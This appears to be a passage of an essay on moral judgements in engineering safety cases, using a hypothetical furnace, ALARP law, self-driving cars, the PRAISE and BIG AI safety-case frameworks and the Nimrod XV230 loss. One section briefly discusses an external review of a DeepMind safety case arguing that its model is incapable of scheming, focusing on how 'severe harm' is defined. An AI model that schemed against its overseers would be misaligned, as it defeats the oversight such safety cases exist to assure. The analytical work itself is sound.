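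The furnace's reviewer could likewise write, "Accept the furnace only if you consider running an unsafe one less than 19 times as bad as turning away a safe one." This leaves the moral judgement to the regulator but makes clear what the regulator has to judge. It is probably the best form for a reviewer's conclusion when the probability is reasonably well founded.

Each household in L'Aquila could choose for itself whether to leave, but the furnace either runs or doesn't, so the regulator has to pick one loss ratio on behalf of workers who may disagree about it.

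### Choices made before anyone calculates a probability

Heather Douglas revived Rudner's argument in 2000 and extended it to earlier stages of research. Schurz discusses her example of experiments in which rats received dioxin, a toxic chemical. Some of the rats had tissue damage on the borderline between cancerous and harmless. Dioxin will look more dangerous if scientists class the borderline cases as cancerous than if they class them as harmless. Douglas argued that the choice should depend partly on the consequences of each possible error.

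Safety engineers have to make similar choices. Suppose the furnace controller shut down the furnace one second late in three of 30,000 tests. The engineers can count these tests as passes, which gives a perfect record, or as failures, which gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 demands, exactly their limit. The reviewer may see only the final figure, and the regulator may not know that anyone made a choice.

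Schurz replies that scientists should mark borderline cases and leave them out of the calculation. But if the engineers leave out the three late shutdowns, the record is again perfect, with 29,997 passes in 29,997 tests, which has the same effect as treating them as harmless. It would be better to calculate the result twice, counting the late shutdowns as failures and then as harmless, and report both. This also serves Schurz's aim of keeping values out, because the regulator can see how much the result depends on that choice.

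MacGillivray recommends this kind of approach for risk assessment. He says that assessors mostly estimate how large a risk is, and regulators compare several ways of dealing with it. He thinks philosophers have misunderstood the field by imagining that assessors test a single hypothesis, such as whether a chemical is toxic, and that regulators then either ban it or don't. When assessors are unsure about a figure or a model, they can try several of each and show how the result changes. The regulator then combines these results with openly stated values.

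He also argues that assessors have no authority to use their own values, because nobody elected them and they are no better at moral reasoning than other people. If each assessor allowed for the consequences of error at every step, nobody could foresee the combined effect. Cautious assumptions about temperature, the valve and human error could together make a furnace look far more dangerous than anyone believes it is, and the regulator might then add a safety margin on top.

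The risk of double counting seems to be the strongest reason for reviewers to aim at accuracy instead of caution. A regulator who uses a high threshold because explosions are terrible needs an accurate probability to compare with it. If the reviewer has already lowered the probability for the same reason, the regulator unknowingly counts the danger twice.

Hicks and colleagues accept that formal methods help but deny that they can remove every judgement. Assessors who use several models still have to choose which models and how many, and MacGillivray himself admits that assessors can rarely describe all the uncertainty formally. Hicks and colleagues conclude that values will influence the result anyway, and that assessors who refuse to think about their values will use them without knowing it.

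Hicks and colleagues agree with MacGillivray that assessors shouldn't impose their personal values, but argue that assessors could use the public's values instead. These might come from elected representatives, an agency's legal mandate or consultation with the people at risk. They compare this with research on human subjects, where scientists have training, guidelines and review boards, so they don't each have to work out the ethics of consent alone. MacGillivray thinks the argument from inductive risk is more sensible when applied to institutions, which have more time and authority than individual assessors. So both sides could support a regulator setting a rule in advance that late shutdowns count as failures. They would still disagree about whether a reviewer should think about the consequences when the rules don't cover a case.

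### Dressel's middle position

In *Inductive risk*, Dressel asks whether an ideal scientist is forced to use moral values and, separately, whether they ought to. He gives the scientific consequences of a choice the weight T and all other consequences the weight 1 − T. An ideal scientist can set T to 1, and then the threshold for accepting a claim depends only on how much a truth would help science and how much an error would harm it. Dressel concludes that scientists need thresholds but don't need moral values to set them.

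However, Dressel thinks that scientists should consider moral consequences when two options are equally good for science. Suppose that two models of the furnace are equally accurate, but one tends to overestimate the temperature and the other to underestimate it. If underestimates could lead to burns, it would be wrong to choose by tossing a coin, because scientists can consider the workers without making the science worse. He expects such ties to be fairly common, because scientists often know a probability only as a range, such as 0.3 to 0.4.

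Dressel argues that if one option is better for science, the ideal scientist should choose it. He allows real scientists to choose otherwise when the benefit to people is significantly greater than the loss to science, but they must then call the choice an ethical one. He would also have academies or research associations set the weights, so that individual scientists don't have to.

He is partly concerned about wishful thinking. If one error is bad enough, evidence can stop affecting the decision. A regulator who thinks that accepting an unsafe furnace is a billion times as bad as rejecting a safe one would need the probability that the furnace is safe to be at least about 0.999999999, which no realistic tests could establish. That regulator can honestly refuse permission on moral grounds, but would mislead people by announcing that the tests had gone badly.

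Dressel's position suits a reviewer better than a regulator. A regulator can't set T to 1, because licensing a furnace isn't meant to advance science. A safety reviewer isn't quite Dressel's ideal scientist either, since a review exists to help somebody decide. But accuracy should still come first, because the regulator needs an honest figure. The reviewer can also avoid many ties by reporting both models' results.

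### The burden of proof

Safety cases usually start from the presumption that a system is unsafe until its developer shows otherwise. This presumption is itself a choice to risk rejecting a safe system rather than accepting an unsafe one. Suppose there is no useful evidence about a furnace and the regulator puts the probability that it is safe at 0.5. If the two errors were equally bad, the threshold for accepting the furnace would also be 0.5, and the regulator would have no reason to prefer either decision. The regulator has a reason to reject the furnace if accepting an unsafe one would be worse than rejecting a safe one.

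The presumption that a system is unsafe can also have a factual basis. If nine out of ten new furnace designs have turned out to be dangerous, the regulator should start from a probability of 0.1 that a new one is safe, and would reject an untested furnace even if rejecting a safe furnace were as bad as approving a dangerous one. People who argue about the burden of proof should make clear whether they disagree about the track record or about the losses, because looking at more furnaces can settle only the first disagreement. Who has to provide the evidence is a separate question, and the developer is often the obvious choice because it knows the system best.

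Statistical tests can shift the burden of proof without anyone noticing. In Schurz's hypothetical example, 25% of 100 rats that receive dioxin develop cancer, compared with 15% of 100 rats that don't. If dioxin had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 4% of the time, which is below the usual limit of 5%, so scientists would call the result significant. With the same percentages but only 20 rats in each group, such a difference would occur by chance more than one time in five, and the result would not be significant. A company can therefore benefit from running a smaller test if the regulator presumes that a chemical is harmless until a test finds significant harm, but a small test works against the company if it has to show that the chemical is safe.

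Placing the burden on developers has drawbacks for others as well as for them. MacGillivray complains that philosophers often describe overregulation as a loss of profits and underregulation as a danger to health. Strict drug testing can delay treatment for people who urgently need it, and a ban on a carcinogenic food additive can lead people to eat something that is worse for them in other ways. He mentions the Delaney Clause, an American rule that no food additive could count as safe if it was found to cause cancer in people or animals. The rule became untenable as scientists found many more carcinogens in food, some far more potent than others.

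Rejecting the new furnace could also be dangerous if the factory would keep using an old one. Suppose that, ignoring the old furnace, the loss from accepting an unsafe new furnace is 99 and the loss from rejecting a safe one is 1. If the old furnace would cause injuries with a loss of 10, that adds 10 to the loss from rejecting the new one, whether or not the new one is safe. L₂ rises from 1 to 11, and L₁, the difference in loss between accepting and rejecting an unsafe furnace, falls from 99 to 89. The threshold drops from 0.99 to 0.89, so a regulator who believes with a probability of 0.95 that the new furnace is safe should now accept it.

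Regulators can also change the losses. They might let the factory run the new furnace for six months with nobody in the hall. If this reduced the loss from accepting an unsafe furnace from 99 to 9, the stricter reviewer's threshold would fall to 0.9, and that reviewer could agree to the trial on the existing evidence. The factory would have to apply again before anyone worked next to the furnace, but by then it would have six months of operating records to show.

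## Does calling a system safe make a moral claim?

When a regulator licenses the new furnace and calls it safe, the regulator may be reporting that serious accidents are unlikely. The regulator may also be judging that it is acceptable for the factory to expose people to the remaining risk.

Whether something is safe doesn't settle whether it is morally acceptable. An experimental operation on a dying patient isn't safe, but the patient may reasonably choose it. If a chemist released a trace of poison over a town as a joke, the air might still be safe to breathe, but the chemist would have had no right to expose anyone to even that small risk.

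Whether a system is safe is a different question from whether it is worth the risk, because the second also depends on the system's benefits. If "safe" meant "worth the risk", a furnace would become safer whenever the price of its products rose, even if nothing in the factory had changed. The phrase "acceptably safe", which is common in safety cases, leaves it unclear whether the author is describing a system or approving it.

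### Values in the description

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), the standard meaning of "risk" in many technical fields is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its severity. If severity is measured in deaths, the risk is the expected number of deaths. A furnace that gives each of 20 workers a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying in a given year has a risk of 20 × 1/5,000, or 0.004 expected deaths per year.

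Measuring safety by deaths alone involves a choice about which harms to count, even though it looks purely descriptive. Suppose engineers expect one furnace to cause one death and no serious burns over a century, and another to cause half a death and 20 serious burns. The second furnace has the lower risk only if a serious burn counts for less than a fortieth of a death, and how much a burn should count can't be determined from test records.

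Somebody also has to decide which events a system should be safe against. Hansson (2006) raises this question in *Safe Design*, using the example of bridges. People normally hold a bridge's designers responsible if it collapses, but not usually if someone climbs an arch and falls, or throws an object at a passing ship. A bridge could therefore be safe on a short list of events and unsafe on a longer one.

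Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* argues that safety must include reducing uncertainty as well as risk. Suppose experts put the yearly chance of an explosion at 1 in 10,000 for each of two furnaces. One design has 30 years of records. The other is new, and the experts admit that the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. On Möller's view, the furnace with the older design would be safer.

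Uncertainty doesn't need to be treated separately from probability if someone can estimate the chance that the experts are wrong and include it in the probability. Hansson doubts that anyone can do so for many new designs, since people may respond to them in unexpected ways. For instance, drivers whose cars had better brakes drove faster or braked later.

*Analysing Safety* (Möller, 2005) concludes that a strictly objective concept of safety cannot be achieved and proposes an "intersubjective" one, which different people can share. A later research project, summarised on CORDIS, the European Union's research database, called safety a "thick" concept, the philosophers' term for words like "cruel" that both describe an action and condemn it. The project concluded that the evaluative side of safety doesn't undermine its objective side. This seems right, because even after people agree to count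 a burn as a hundredth of a death, engineers can be right or wrong about which furnace has the lower risk.

Safety in this descriptive sense comes in degrees. Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015), in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, found that people often use "safe" comparatively, as in calling one road safer than another, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing meaning. A licence is all-or-nothing, however, so a regulator has to decide how safe a system must be to get one.

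### The missing premise

Suppose the engineers want to prove the verdict, and argue like this:

1. The furnace causes at most 0.004 expected deaths per year.
2. Therefore its remaining risk is acceptable.

This argument isn't valid, but the engineers could repair it by adding the premise that a risk of up to 0.01 expected deaths per year is acceptable for a furnace of this kind. The limit of one in a million served the same purpose in Rushby's control-system proof.

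More facts about the furnace could not replace the added premise. A valid argument remains valid whatever its words mean. If premises that never mention acceptability could prove that the risk is acceptable, they would also prove that it is unacceptable, since the two arguments would differ only in a word that the premises don't contain. Premises that prove both cannot all be true, so no true premises of this kind can prove that the risk is acceptable.

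The idea that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" goes back to David Hume. In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior found an exception. From "the furnace has two valves" it follows that "either the furnace has two valves or its risk is acceptable", because an "either/or" statement is true if one of its parts is. If the longer statement counts as moral, then a moral conclusion follows from a plain fact. If it doesn't, then combining it with another non-moral statement, "the furnace does *not* have two valves", implies that the risk is acceptable, which is a moral conclusion.

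Prior's objection is a serious problem for anyone who wants to divide all statements into moral and non-moral ones, but it doesn't help the furnace engineers. They can derive the either/or statement from the valves, but they could just as easily derive "either the furnace has two valves or its risk is unacceptable", and neither statement settles what the regulator should do. To get from the either/or statement to the verdict, they would also have to claim that the furnace doesn't have two valves, which contradicts their starting point.

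Some philosophers think moral words can be defined in terms of facts. An engineer who agreed might define an acceptable design as the one with the fewest expected deaths. The verdict would then follow from the facts, but only with this definition as the added premise, and the people who live near the furnace could dispute it.

An engineer can avoid making a moral claim by reporting someone else's. "The furnace's risk is within the regulator's limit" is a factual statement, even if the engineer thinks the limit is far too high. The engineer endorses the limit only by going on to conclude that the factory may run the furnace. If the engineer just writes "safe", readers may not be able to tell whether the engineer is reporting the limit or endorsing it.

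### How British law supplies the premise

Laws and standards usually give engineers the premise about what is acceptable. British law requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers call this reducing risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Menon and Alexander explain in *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* that the requirement applies to the overall risk from a system.

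The Court of Appeal explained "reasonably practicable" in 1949 in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when the side of an underground road collapsed. An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, but doesn't have to make that sacrifice if they can show it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The test is therefore weighted towards safety, because a precaution is still compulsory when the sacrifice seems somewhat greater than the risk justifies.

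Suppose the furnace, with its 0.004 expected deaths per year, will run for 20 years. A new guard would prevent all of these deaths, or 0.08 in total. If the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, the guard brings a benefit of £160,000. The regulator also has to decide when a cost is grossly disproportionate:

| Cost of the guard | Cost divided by benefit | If more than 3 times is gross | If more than 10 times is gross |
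|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 0.6 | Required | Required |
| £1 million | 6.25 | Not required | Required |
| £2 million | 12.5 | Not required | Not required |

Two people who accept the same evidence can therefore disagree about the £2 million, or about whether the £1 million guard is compulsory. Adams (2009), in *Risk Management*, lists questions left over from a 2006 seminar at the Royal Academy of Engineering. They include why risk managers cannot agree on a common value for preventing a fatality, and why some institutions pretend that a calculation can settle their risk management problems.

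Hansson gives an example in which the calculation seems to lead to the wrong decision. A shipbuilder designs a ship so unlikely to sink that lifeboats would cost over $1 billion for each life they could be expected to save. The money would save far more lives elsewhere, but Hansson thinks that a good engineer should still fit the lifeboats, because the calculation might be wrong.

The possibility that a risk calculation is wrong can greatly change the case for a safety measure. Suppose lifeboats cost $10 million and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the calculated chance of sinking is 1 in 100,000. The lifeboats would save 0.01 lives on average, at $1 billion per life. But if there is a one in ten chance that the calculation is wrong and the true chance of sinking is 1 in 100, they would save about one life on average, at about $10 million per life. Hansson would doubt that anyone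 could justify the figure of one in ten, which is partly why he wants engineers to keep a second barrier whatever the calculated risk.

The ALARP test also leaves some choices open. Menon and Alexander point out that several designs of one system can all be ALARP but balance its risks differently. For example, a self-driving car with more sensitive sensors is less likely to miss an object on the road but more likely to brake suddenly for something that isn't there. Pedestrians might prefer the more sensitive sensors, but drivers following the car might not.

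### Equal deaths, different people

The law may also treat a risk differently depending on who bears it. In guidance published in 2001, the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, suggested that a yearly risk of death is generally unacceptable above 1 in 1,000 for workers and above 1 in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them in the wider interest of society. Below these limits the ALARP test applies, and a risk below about 1 in a million is broadly acceptable for both groups.

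Suppose that the furnace's fumes can go in one of three directions, at the same cost:

| | Vent into the hall | Short chimney | Tall chimney |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 20 workers | 20 neighbours | 4,000 neighbours |
| Yearly chance of death for each | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Under the 2001 guidance | Tolerable if ALARP | Unacceptable | About the limit of broadly acceptable |

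If "safe" means that the furnace causes no more than 0.004 expected deaths per year, the furnace is equally safe with all three designs, and the same evidence could prove that it is. However, the difference between the hall vent and the short chimney seems morally important. The workers know about the fumes, have agreed to work there, and earn wages from the furnace, while the neighbours haven't agreed to anything and don't benefit from it.

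Ross and Athanassoulis, in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, distinguish three roles in a risky decision: the person who makes it, those it may harm, and those who may benefit. They compare an ordinary driver with somebody who plays Russian roulette on an unsuspecting victim. Both expose others to a risk of death, but nearly everyone benefits from driving, society has broadly agreed to it, and road users share the risk. The victim of Russian roulette has no part in the decision and gains nothing. The short chimney resembles Russian roulette in these two respects, although making useful goods is a much better reason for taking a risk.

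Ross and Athanassoulis conclude that a risk can be acceptable to a decision-maker without being morally acceptable. A company that owns the furnace and cares only about profit could rationally choose the short chimney. Whether that choice is morally acceptable depends on the aims behind it as well as the probabilities.

Who consents and who benefits isn't always so clear. A worker who can't find another job hasn't consented very freely to the hall vent. Some neighbours may benefit from the factory because they have relatives there or own shops that depend on it. Ross and Athanassoulis's claim that all road users share the risk equally is also doubtful, since a pedestrian has much less protection than the driver of a large car.

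The tall chimney raises a different disagreement. Compared with the short chimney, it reduces each person's risk two-hundredfold but exposes 200 times as many people, so the expected number of deaths remains one in 250 years. Somebody who cares only about the total would see no improvement, but somebody who considers how strong a complaint each neighbour has would see a large improvement. Engineers can calculate every figure in the table without choosing between these views, though the 2001 limits on individual risk support the second.

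A contract can keep moral questions about safety from coming up. Rae, Megone and colleagues (2015), in *The Ethics of Acceptable Safety*, warn that contractual limits don't necessarily match the boundaries of ethical responsibility. If a furnace supplier's contract covers only the hall where the furnace stands, the supplier could meet every requirement by sending the fumes outside through a short chimney.

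### Ethics in the requirements for self-driving cars

Some researchers want safety cases to include an explicit argument for the moral part of the safety claim. Menon and Alexander apply this idea to self-driving cars. They cite a study's estimate that introducing these cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, instead of waiting, could prevent 500,000 road deaths over 50 years. That total doesn't show whose risk would fall and whose would rise. The cars might protect their passengers very well but make the roads more dangerous for cyclists.

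Self-driving cars also transfer responsibility for risk. A human driver who takes a corner too fast is in danger too, but the engineers who program a self-driving car are usually not in it when it crashes. Informed consent is also difficult, because people need an accurate idea of a risk to consent to it. Menon and Alexander argue that the people most likely to underestimate the danger from these cars are also likely to bear more of it, because they have less economic power.

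One method turns an ethical position into safety requirements, then uses a structured argument to show that a self-driving car meets them. Suppose the car is between a small car and a truck. Keeping closer to the small car protects the self-driving car's passengers, who would be more badly hurt in a collision with the truck. Keeping closer to the truck reduces the overall risk, because a collision with the truck is less likely to injure the people in the other vehicle. The developer has to choose a policy, translate it into a rule about the car's position in its lane, and supply evidence that the car follows the rule.

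This method doesn't show that the policy is right, and Menon and Alexander don't claim it does. They recommend no particular set of principles and assume only that developers comply with human rights law. A developer could announce that its cars always put passengers first and prove that they do. This might even help sales, since research that Menon and Alexander cite found that potential customers prefer such cars. The argument would be sound, but the driver of the small car would still have a complaint. The method's benefit is that this driver could find out what the policy is and object to it.

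### Arguing that nobody could reasonably object

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022), in *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, go further and propose a moral standard. Using a system is ethically acceptable, on their account, if none of the people it affects could reasonably object to its use in the intended setting. Their template, called PRAISE, asks developers to argue for four main claims:

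- The system benefits the people it affects.
- It doesn't cause them unjustified harm.
- It respects their ability to live by their own reasons.
- The benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are distributed fairly.

A fifth principle, transparency, supports the other four by requiring openness about the system and the argument itself. The short chimney would probably fail to satisfy the claim about distribution. Its neighbours would bear the risk and get no benefit, and they could point out that the hall vent would cost no more.

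But the workers could object to the hall vent for the same reason, since the short chimney would spare them. The factory's customers might object if the company built no furnace at all. Someone will object to every option, so the decision depends on which objections are reasonable. A reviewer who thinks wages and consent answer the workers' objection will approve the hall vent, and one who thinks the workers had no real choice will reject it. PRAISE identifies what the reviewers should argue about but doesn't settle their disagreement.

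Porter and colleagues intend the template to support human judgement and don't want anyone to fill it in mechanically. They demonstrate it on an imaginary robot taxi service. The example shows that people can build an argument from the template, but not that reviewers who use one reach better or more consistent decisions.

They also want the people a system affects to help build and check each case. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, had argued that such participation is necessary to give an ethical argument moral legitimacy, and that it helps overcome worries about "ethics washing", where a company makes a project look ethical without changing it. Participation would help at the furnace because neighbours may know things the engineers don't, such as which houses have children with asthma. But a company that chooses the participants and decides when to stop listening could use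 the consultation as ethics washing.

Even a fair consultation shows only that the participants accept the risk. *Bridging the Gap between Social Acceptance and Ethical Acceptability* warns that studies of acceptance can miss important moral questions, especially when a technology puts people in other countries or later generations at risk. A village might vote to accept a nuclear waste store because it brings jobs, but the people living there in 500 years cannot vote and will not get the jobs.

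### The BIG Argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) places an ethics argument based on PRAISE within a larger "balanced, integrated and grounded" (BIG) structure. The ethics argument weighs safety against values such as privacy and fairness. Other arguments cover the whole system in which an AI model operates, models trained for one purpose, and general-purpose models.

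The BIG Argument is structured to connect moral and technical claims. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For a patient whose blood pressure is already high, the system might recommend a drug that raises it further. Developers can penalise the model for such recommendations during training, and a reviewer should be able to trace this technical measure to the harm it is meant to prevent. The reviewer can then ask whether the hospital has accepted a higher risk to some patients in exchange for faster treatment of others.

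Habli and colleagues expect conflicts between values to be common. They want the people affected, or representatives such as regulators, to understand and accept how developers resolve them. They also write that safety should not come "unjustifiably" at the expense of other values, but someone still has to decide which sacrifices are justified. The word "reasonably" in PRAISE leaves the main question open in a similar way.

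A broad top claim can also hide a low level of safety. If the claim is that the hospital's use of the AI system is ethical overall, large benefits to most patients might outweigh a serious danger to a few. A doctor who reads only that claim might conclude that the system is safe for everyone. The separate safety arguments within the structure reduce this problem, but only for readers who look at them.

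Habli and colleagues acknowledge critics who find little robust evidence that regulation through safety cases works. Adding ethics to safety cases may therefore not make their results more reliable, but it does make it harder for developers to leave their moral assumptions unstated.

### Who decides what severe harm is?

Google DeepMind's safety case does not define "severe harm", and the dispute over the term shows how a single phrase can contain a moral judgement. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, other DeepMind researchers in 2025 described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and added that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide whether a given harm is severe.

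DeepMind has a good reason for this position. A company that decides which harms are severe also decides how much damage it may risk doing to others, and it has an interest in counting few harms as severe. The reviewers replied that society has reached no consensus on this, so DeepMind must state what scale of harm its case covers. They also criticised DeepMind for not explaining why it gave no assurance about lesser harms.

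The two positions are compatible if DeepMind separates what its argument covers from what society should tolerate. For example, it could claim that its model cannot cause an event that kills 1,000 or more people, and state that the argument doesn't cover smaller events. This claim is descriptive, outsiders can check it, and it doesn't imply that 999 deaths would be acceptable. The decision-maker would still have to judge whether protection against only the largest events is enough. A developer could also make its claim easier to prove by setting a very high death threshold.

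The definition of severe harm also affects which premises are true. The CrowdStrike outage counts against DeepMind's premise about human oversight because the reviewers' definition includes losses above $1 billion. If society decided that only deaths matter, a purely financial loss of that size would no longer refute the premise. It is also unclear whether such a loss would "significantly harm humanity".

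Legislators have started to decide, on society's behalf, which harms count as catastrophic. A 2025 California law on advanced AI defines a "catastrophic risk" partly as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Its casualty threshold is lower than the reviewers' range of 100 to 1,000 deaths. A developer in California could use the legal figure in its safety case without claiming to have settled the moral question, but people elsewhere, who had no vote on the law, could still ask why the figure should apply to them.

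## What should change in how safety cases are written and reviewed?

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had reached a pipe at about 400 degrees, in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression. A safety case for the Nimrod was completed the year before.

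### The Nimrod safety case

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reprints the executive summary, which criticises three organisations. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the safety case, a Ministry of Defence project team carried out the third, and QinetiQ was the independent adviser.

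BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified". Hazard H73, a fire started by the hot pipe, was both. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave the impression that it had finished and deliberately didn't disclose how many hazards it had left open. The project team failed to read the reports carefully, and QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of them. The project team then assessed the outstanding hazards itself and rated H73 "Tolerable".

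Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the Nimrod safety case was signed off during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon. Very few people at the aircraft's home base knew that the safety case existed.

People accepted the Nimrod's safety case even though it relied on the false premise that the fire hazard, H73, was tolerable. The argument was unsound, so the accident doesn't show that a sound argument can fail. The Nimrod's engineers had listed H73, whereas nobody had listed the carbon monoxide leak in the furnace example. A theorem prover would have rejected the Nimrod argument while H73 was still open, because it lacked a premise that anyone had dealt with the hazard. Once the project team had rated H73 "Tolerable", the prover would have accepted the argument.

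Haddon-Cave's inquiry put much of the carelessness down to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway", because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was real evidence, but much of it came from a different kind of use. XV230 entered service in 1969, British Aerospace fitted permanent equipment for air-to-air refuelling in about 1989, and the RAF began to fly the Nimrods much harder in the late 1990s. The inquiry concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during air-to-air refuelling, so the first 20 years could reveal little about this danger. In November 2004, while people were still working on the safety case, a section of the hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod.

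### What the review recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted the Ministry of Defence to keep safety cases but call them "Risk Cases", so that the people writing them would think about managing risk instead of assuming safety. He wanted the armed services or their regulator to write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. He also wanted them to be short, and complained that consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and that minor hazards received as much attention as catastrophic ones.

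He also proposed defining a risk case as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". This changes the top claim, but somebody must still judge when the cost of a precaution is grossly disproportionate. The new definition would not have made the rating of H73 more accurate. Giving maintenance crews a major role might have, because the Nimrod had a history of fuel leaks.

Haddon-Cave (2009) noted in *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, that the Ministry had accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases. But the Ministry's 2023 standard still requires contractors to make a valid case that a system is safe, so the standard does not use the new definition. The lessons did reach other industries. ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide on safety cases with an appendix on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave listed.

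Many of his criticisms were old. Witnesses at Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had complained years earlier that outside consultants wrote safety cases and that auditors followed paper trails. Publishing a list of faults doesn't seem to stop people from repeating them, so the proposals below matter mainly for what they would make authors and reviewers do.

### Separating confidence from safety

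Safety cases often mix claims about the system, such as "the furnace's gas valve closes when the flame goes out", with claims about the work behind the evidence, such as "the testers followed the test plan". *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating these claims into two linked arguments. The safety argument would contain only claims about the system that bear directly on how a hazard is caused or prevented. A confidence argument would give the reasons for believing the safety argument.

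Authors would mark each point where the safety argument takes something for granted and attach a confidence argument there. In the furnace case, these points would include:

- the step from the two subclaims to the top claim, which assumes that controlling overheating and gas build-up is enough
- the list of hazards, which has to suit this furnace in this factory
- the link from the 30,000 tests to the claim about the controller, which assumes that the tests were good enough

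Each confidence argument gives grounds for believing the assumption, identifies what is still unknown, and explains why the unknowns are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues use the unknowns to guide a search for evidence against the system. For instance, if nobody has analysed a program for infinite loops, reviewers should ask how likely an analysis would be to find one.

The proposal mainly helps reviewers judge whether the premises are true. It also makes authors justify the list of hazards, which helps reviewers judge whether the claim fits the decision. Deciding that an unknown is too small to worry about is still a judgement about acceptable risk.

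Hawkins and colleagues illustrate the method with a hypothetical drug pump. The example shows that authors can use the method, but doesn't show that it helps reviewers find more errors. Graydon, a co-author, later criticised the proposal's vague terms. Another problem is that a busy manager might read the short safety argument and skip the confidence argument, which contains the doubts. Assurance 2.0 keeps its side-claims in the main argument, which makes them harder to miss but the argument longer. Neither arrangement helps when people sign off a safety case without reading it, as happened with Nimrod.

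### Looking for ways the system could be unsafe

Nancy Leveson, whose advice DeepMind's reviewers followed, has long criticised safety cases for encouraging authors to look only for evidence that they are right. She also objects that developers often write the case after the design is finished, when it is too late to change it. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) responds to these criticisms with a method that needs no new notation or software.

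Authors write one level of the argument, then look for challenges to it. Before writing the next level, they decide how to answer each challenge and do so, which can mean changing the design. When the case is ready, independent reviewers examine it, and afterwards somebody has to monitor the system and update the case.

Hawkins uses the example of an insulin pump. The first level of the argument is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, meaning use that follows the user's guide, because its developers have addressed the risks of low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. A critic could ask at this point whether there is a fourth hazard, or how many patients follow the guide. These questions take little work to address before anyone has built a detailed argument on the three hazards. In the furnace case, a question about exhaust gases would ideally come before the engineers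 ran 30,000 tests of the controller and valve.

Hawkins also wants a separate argument about how people operate the system. Designers would list the claims that depend on operators, such as the claim that somebody cleans the flame sensor every month, and operators would check and maintain them. Haddon-Cave complained that safety cases for old military aircraft described the aircraft as originally designed and ignored decades of deterioration. An operational argument would give maintenance crews an obvious place to record that a seal is wearing out.

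This method helps test whether the premises are true and whether the claim fits, but it doesn't determine how much risk is acceptable. Hawkins supports it with reasoning and a simplified example. It could also become a routine in which authors record only the challenges they can easily answer. A challenger who gets credit for finding faults, or who will have to use the system, has less reason to pick easy challenges.

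The advice is harder to follow when a system has already been in use for decades. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York thought it counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that somebody should have written when the system was new. They advised looking for hazards, assessing the existing controls and deciding where to spend money first. They preferred claiming that "the risks are controlled" to claiming that the system is safe, and wanted the case to show where more work was needed.

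### Independent review with counter-arguments

The Nimrod had an independent adviser, so independence alone is not enough. According to the executive summary in Parallel Project Training, QinetiQ never clarified its role, sent someone who was poorly briefed to the critical handover meeting, and asked no intelligent questions there. A review should therefore produce something that only a person who had read the safety case could write.

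A written counter-argument would do this. For H73, a reviewer would have had to give the best reasons for thinking the fire hazard was not tolerable. These reasons were not hard to find, because the Nimrod's safety case did not address the lack of fire suppression in a bay where fuel and very hot pipes were close together. The project team would then have had to answer in writing or change the aircraft.

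Counter-arguments can expose false premises and top claims that are too broad. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case used the CrowdStrike outage to show that its top claim was too broad. Their review is good evidence that the method finds faults, but not that it finds more faults than an ordinary review or makes systems safer. Greenwell and colleagues' two reviewers agreed on few of the fallacies they found, which is a reason to have several people write their objections separately before they meet.

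Reviewers should also look at the system itself. Haddon-Cave found that some consultants who wrote military safety cases might never have seen the type of aircraft they were writing about. A reviewer who reads only the documents can check whether they agree with each other, but not whether they match the aircraft.

The main drawback is time, as the DeepMind review took about four person-months. Reviewers could save time by writing counter-arguments only for the hazards that would do the most damage, as long as they check the safety case's hazard ratings. They could have missed H73 because of its rating.

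### Recording who set the limits

A rating of "Tolerable" combines an estimate of how likely and how harmful a fire is with a judgement about how much risk aircrew should have to bear. If a safety case lists the two separately, engineers can challenge the estimate and aircrew can challenge the judgement.

The same mixture occurs in AI safety cases. Buhl and colleagues use "safe enough" interchangeably with "does not pose unacceptable risk", so anyone who relies on such a claim needs to know who decided what is unacceptable. For each limit, the authors could record:

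- what the limit is, and which decision it is for
- who set it, and by what authority
- who bears the remaining risk, and whether they had any say
- which harms the claim leaves out

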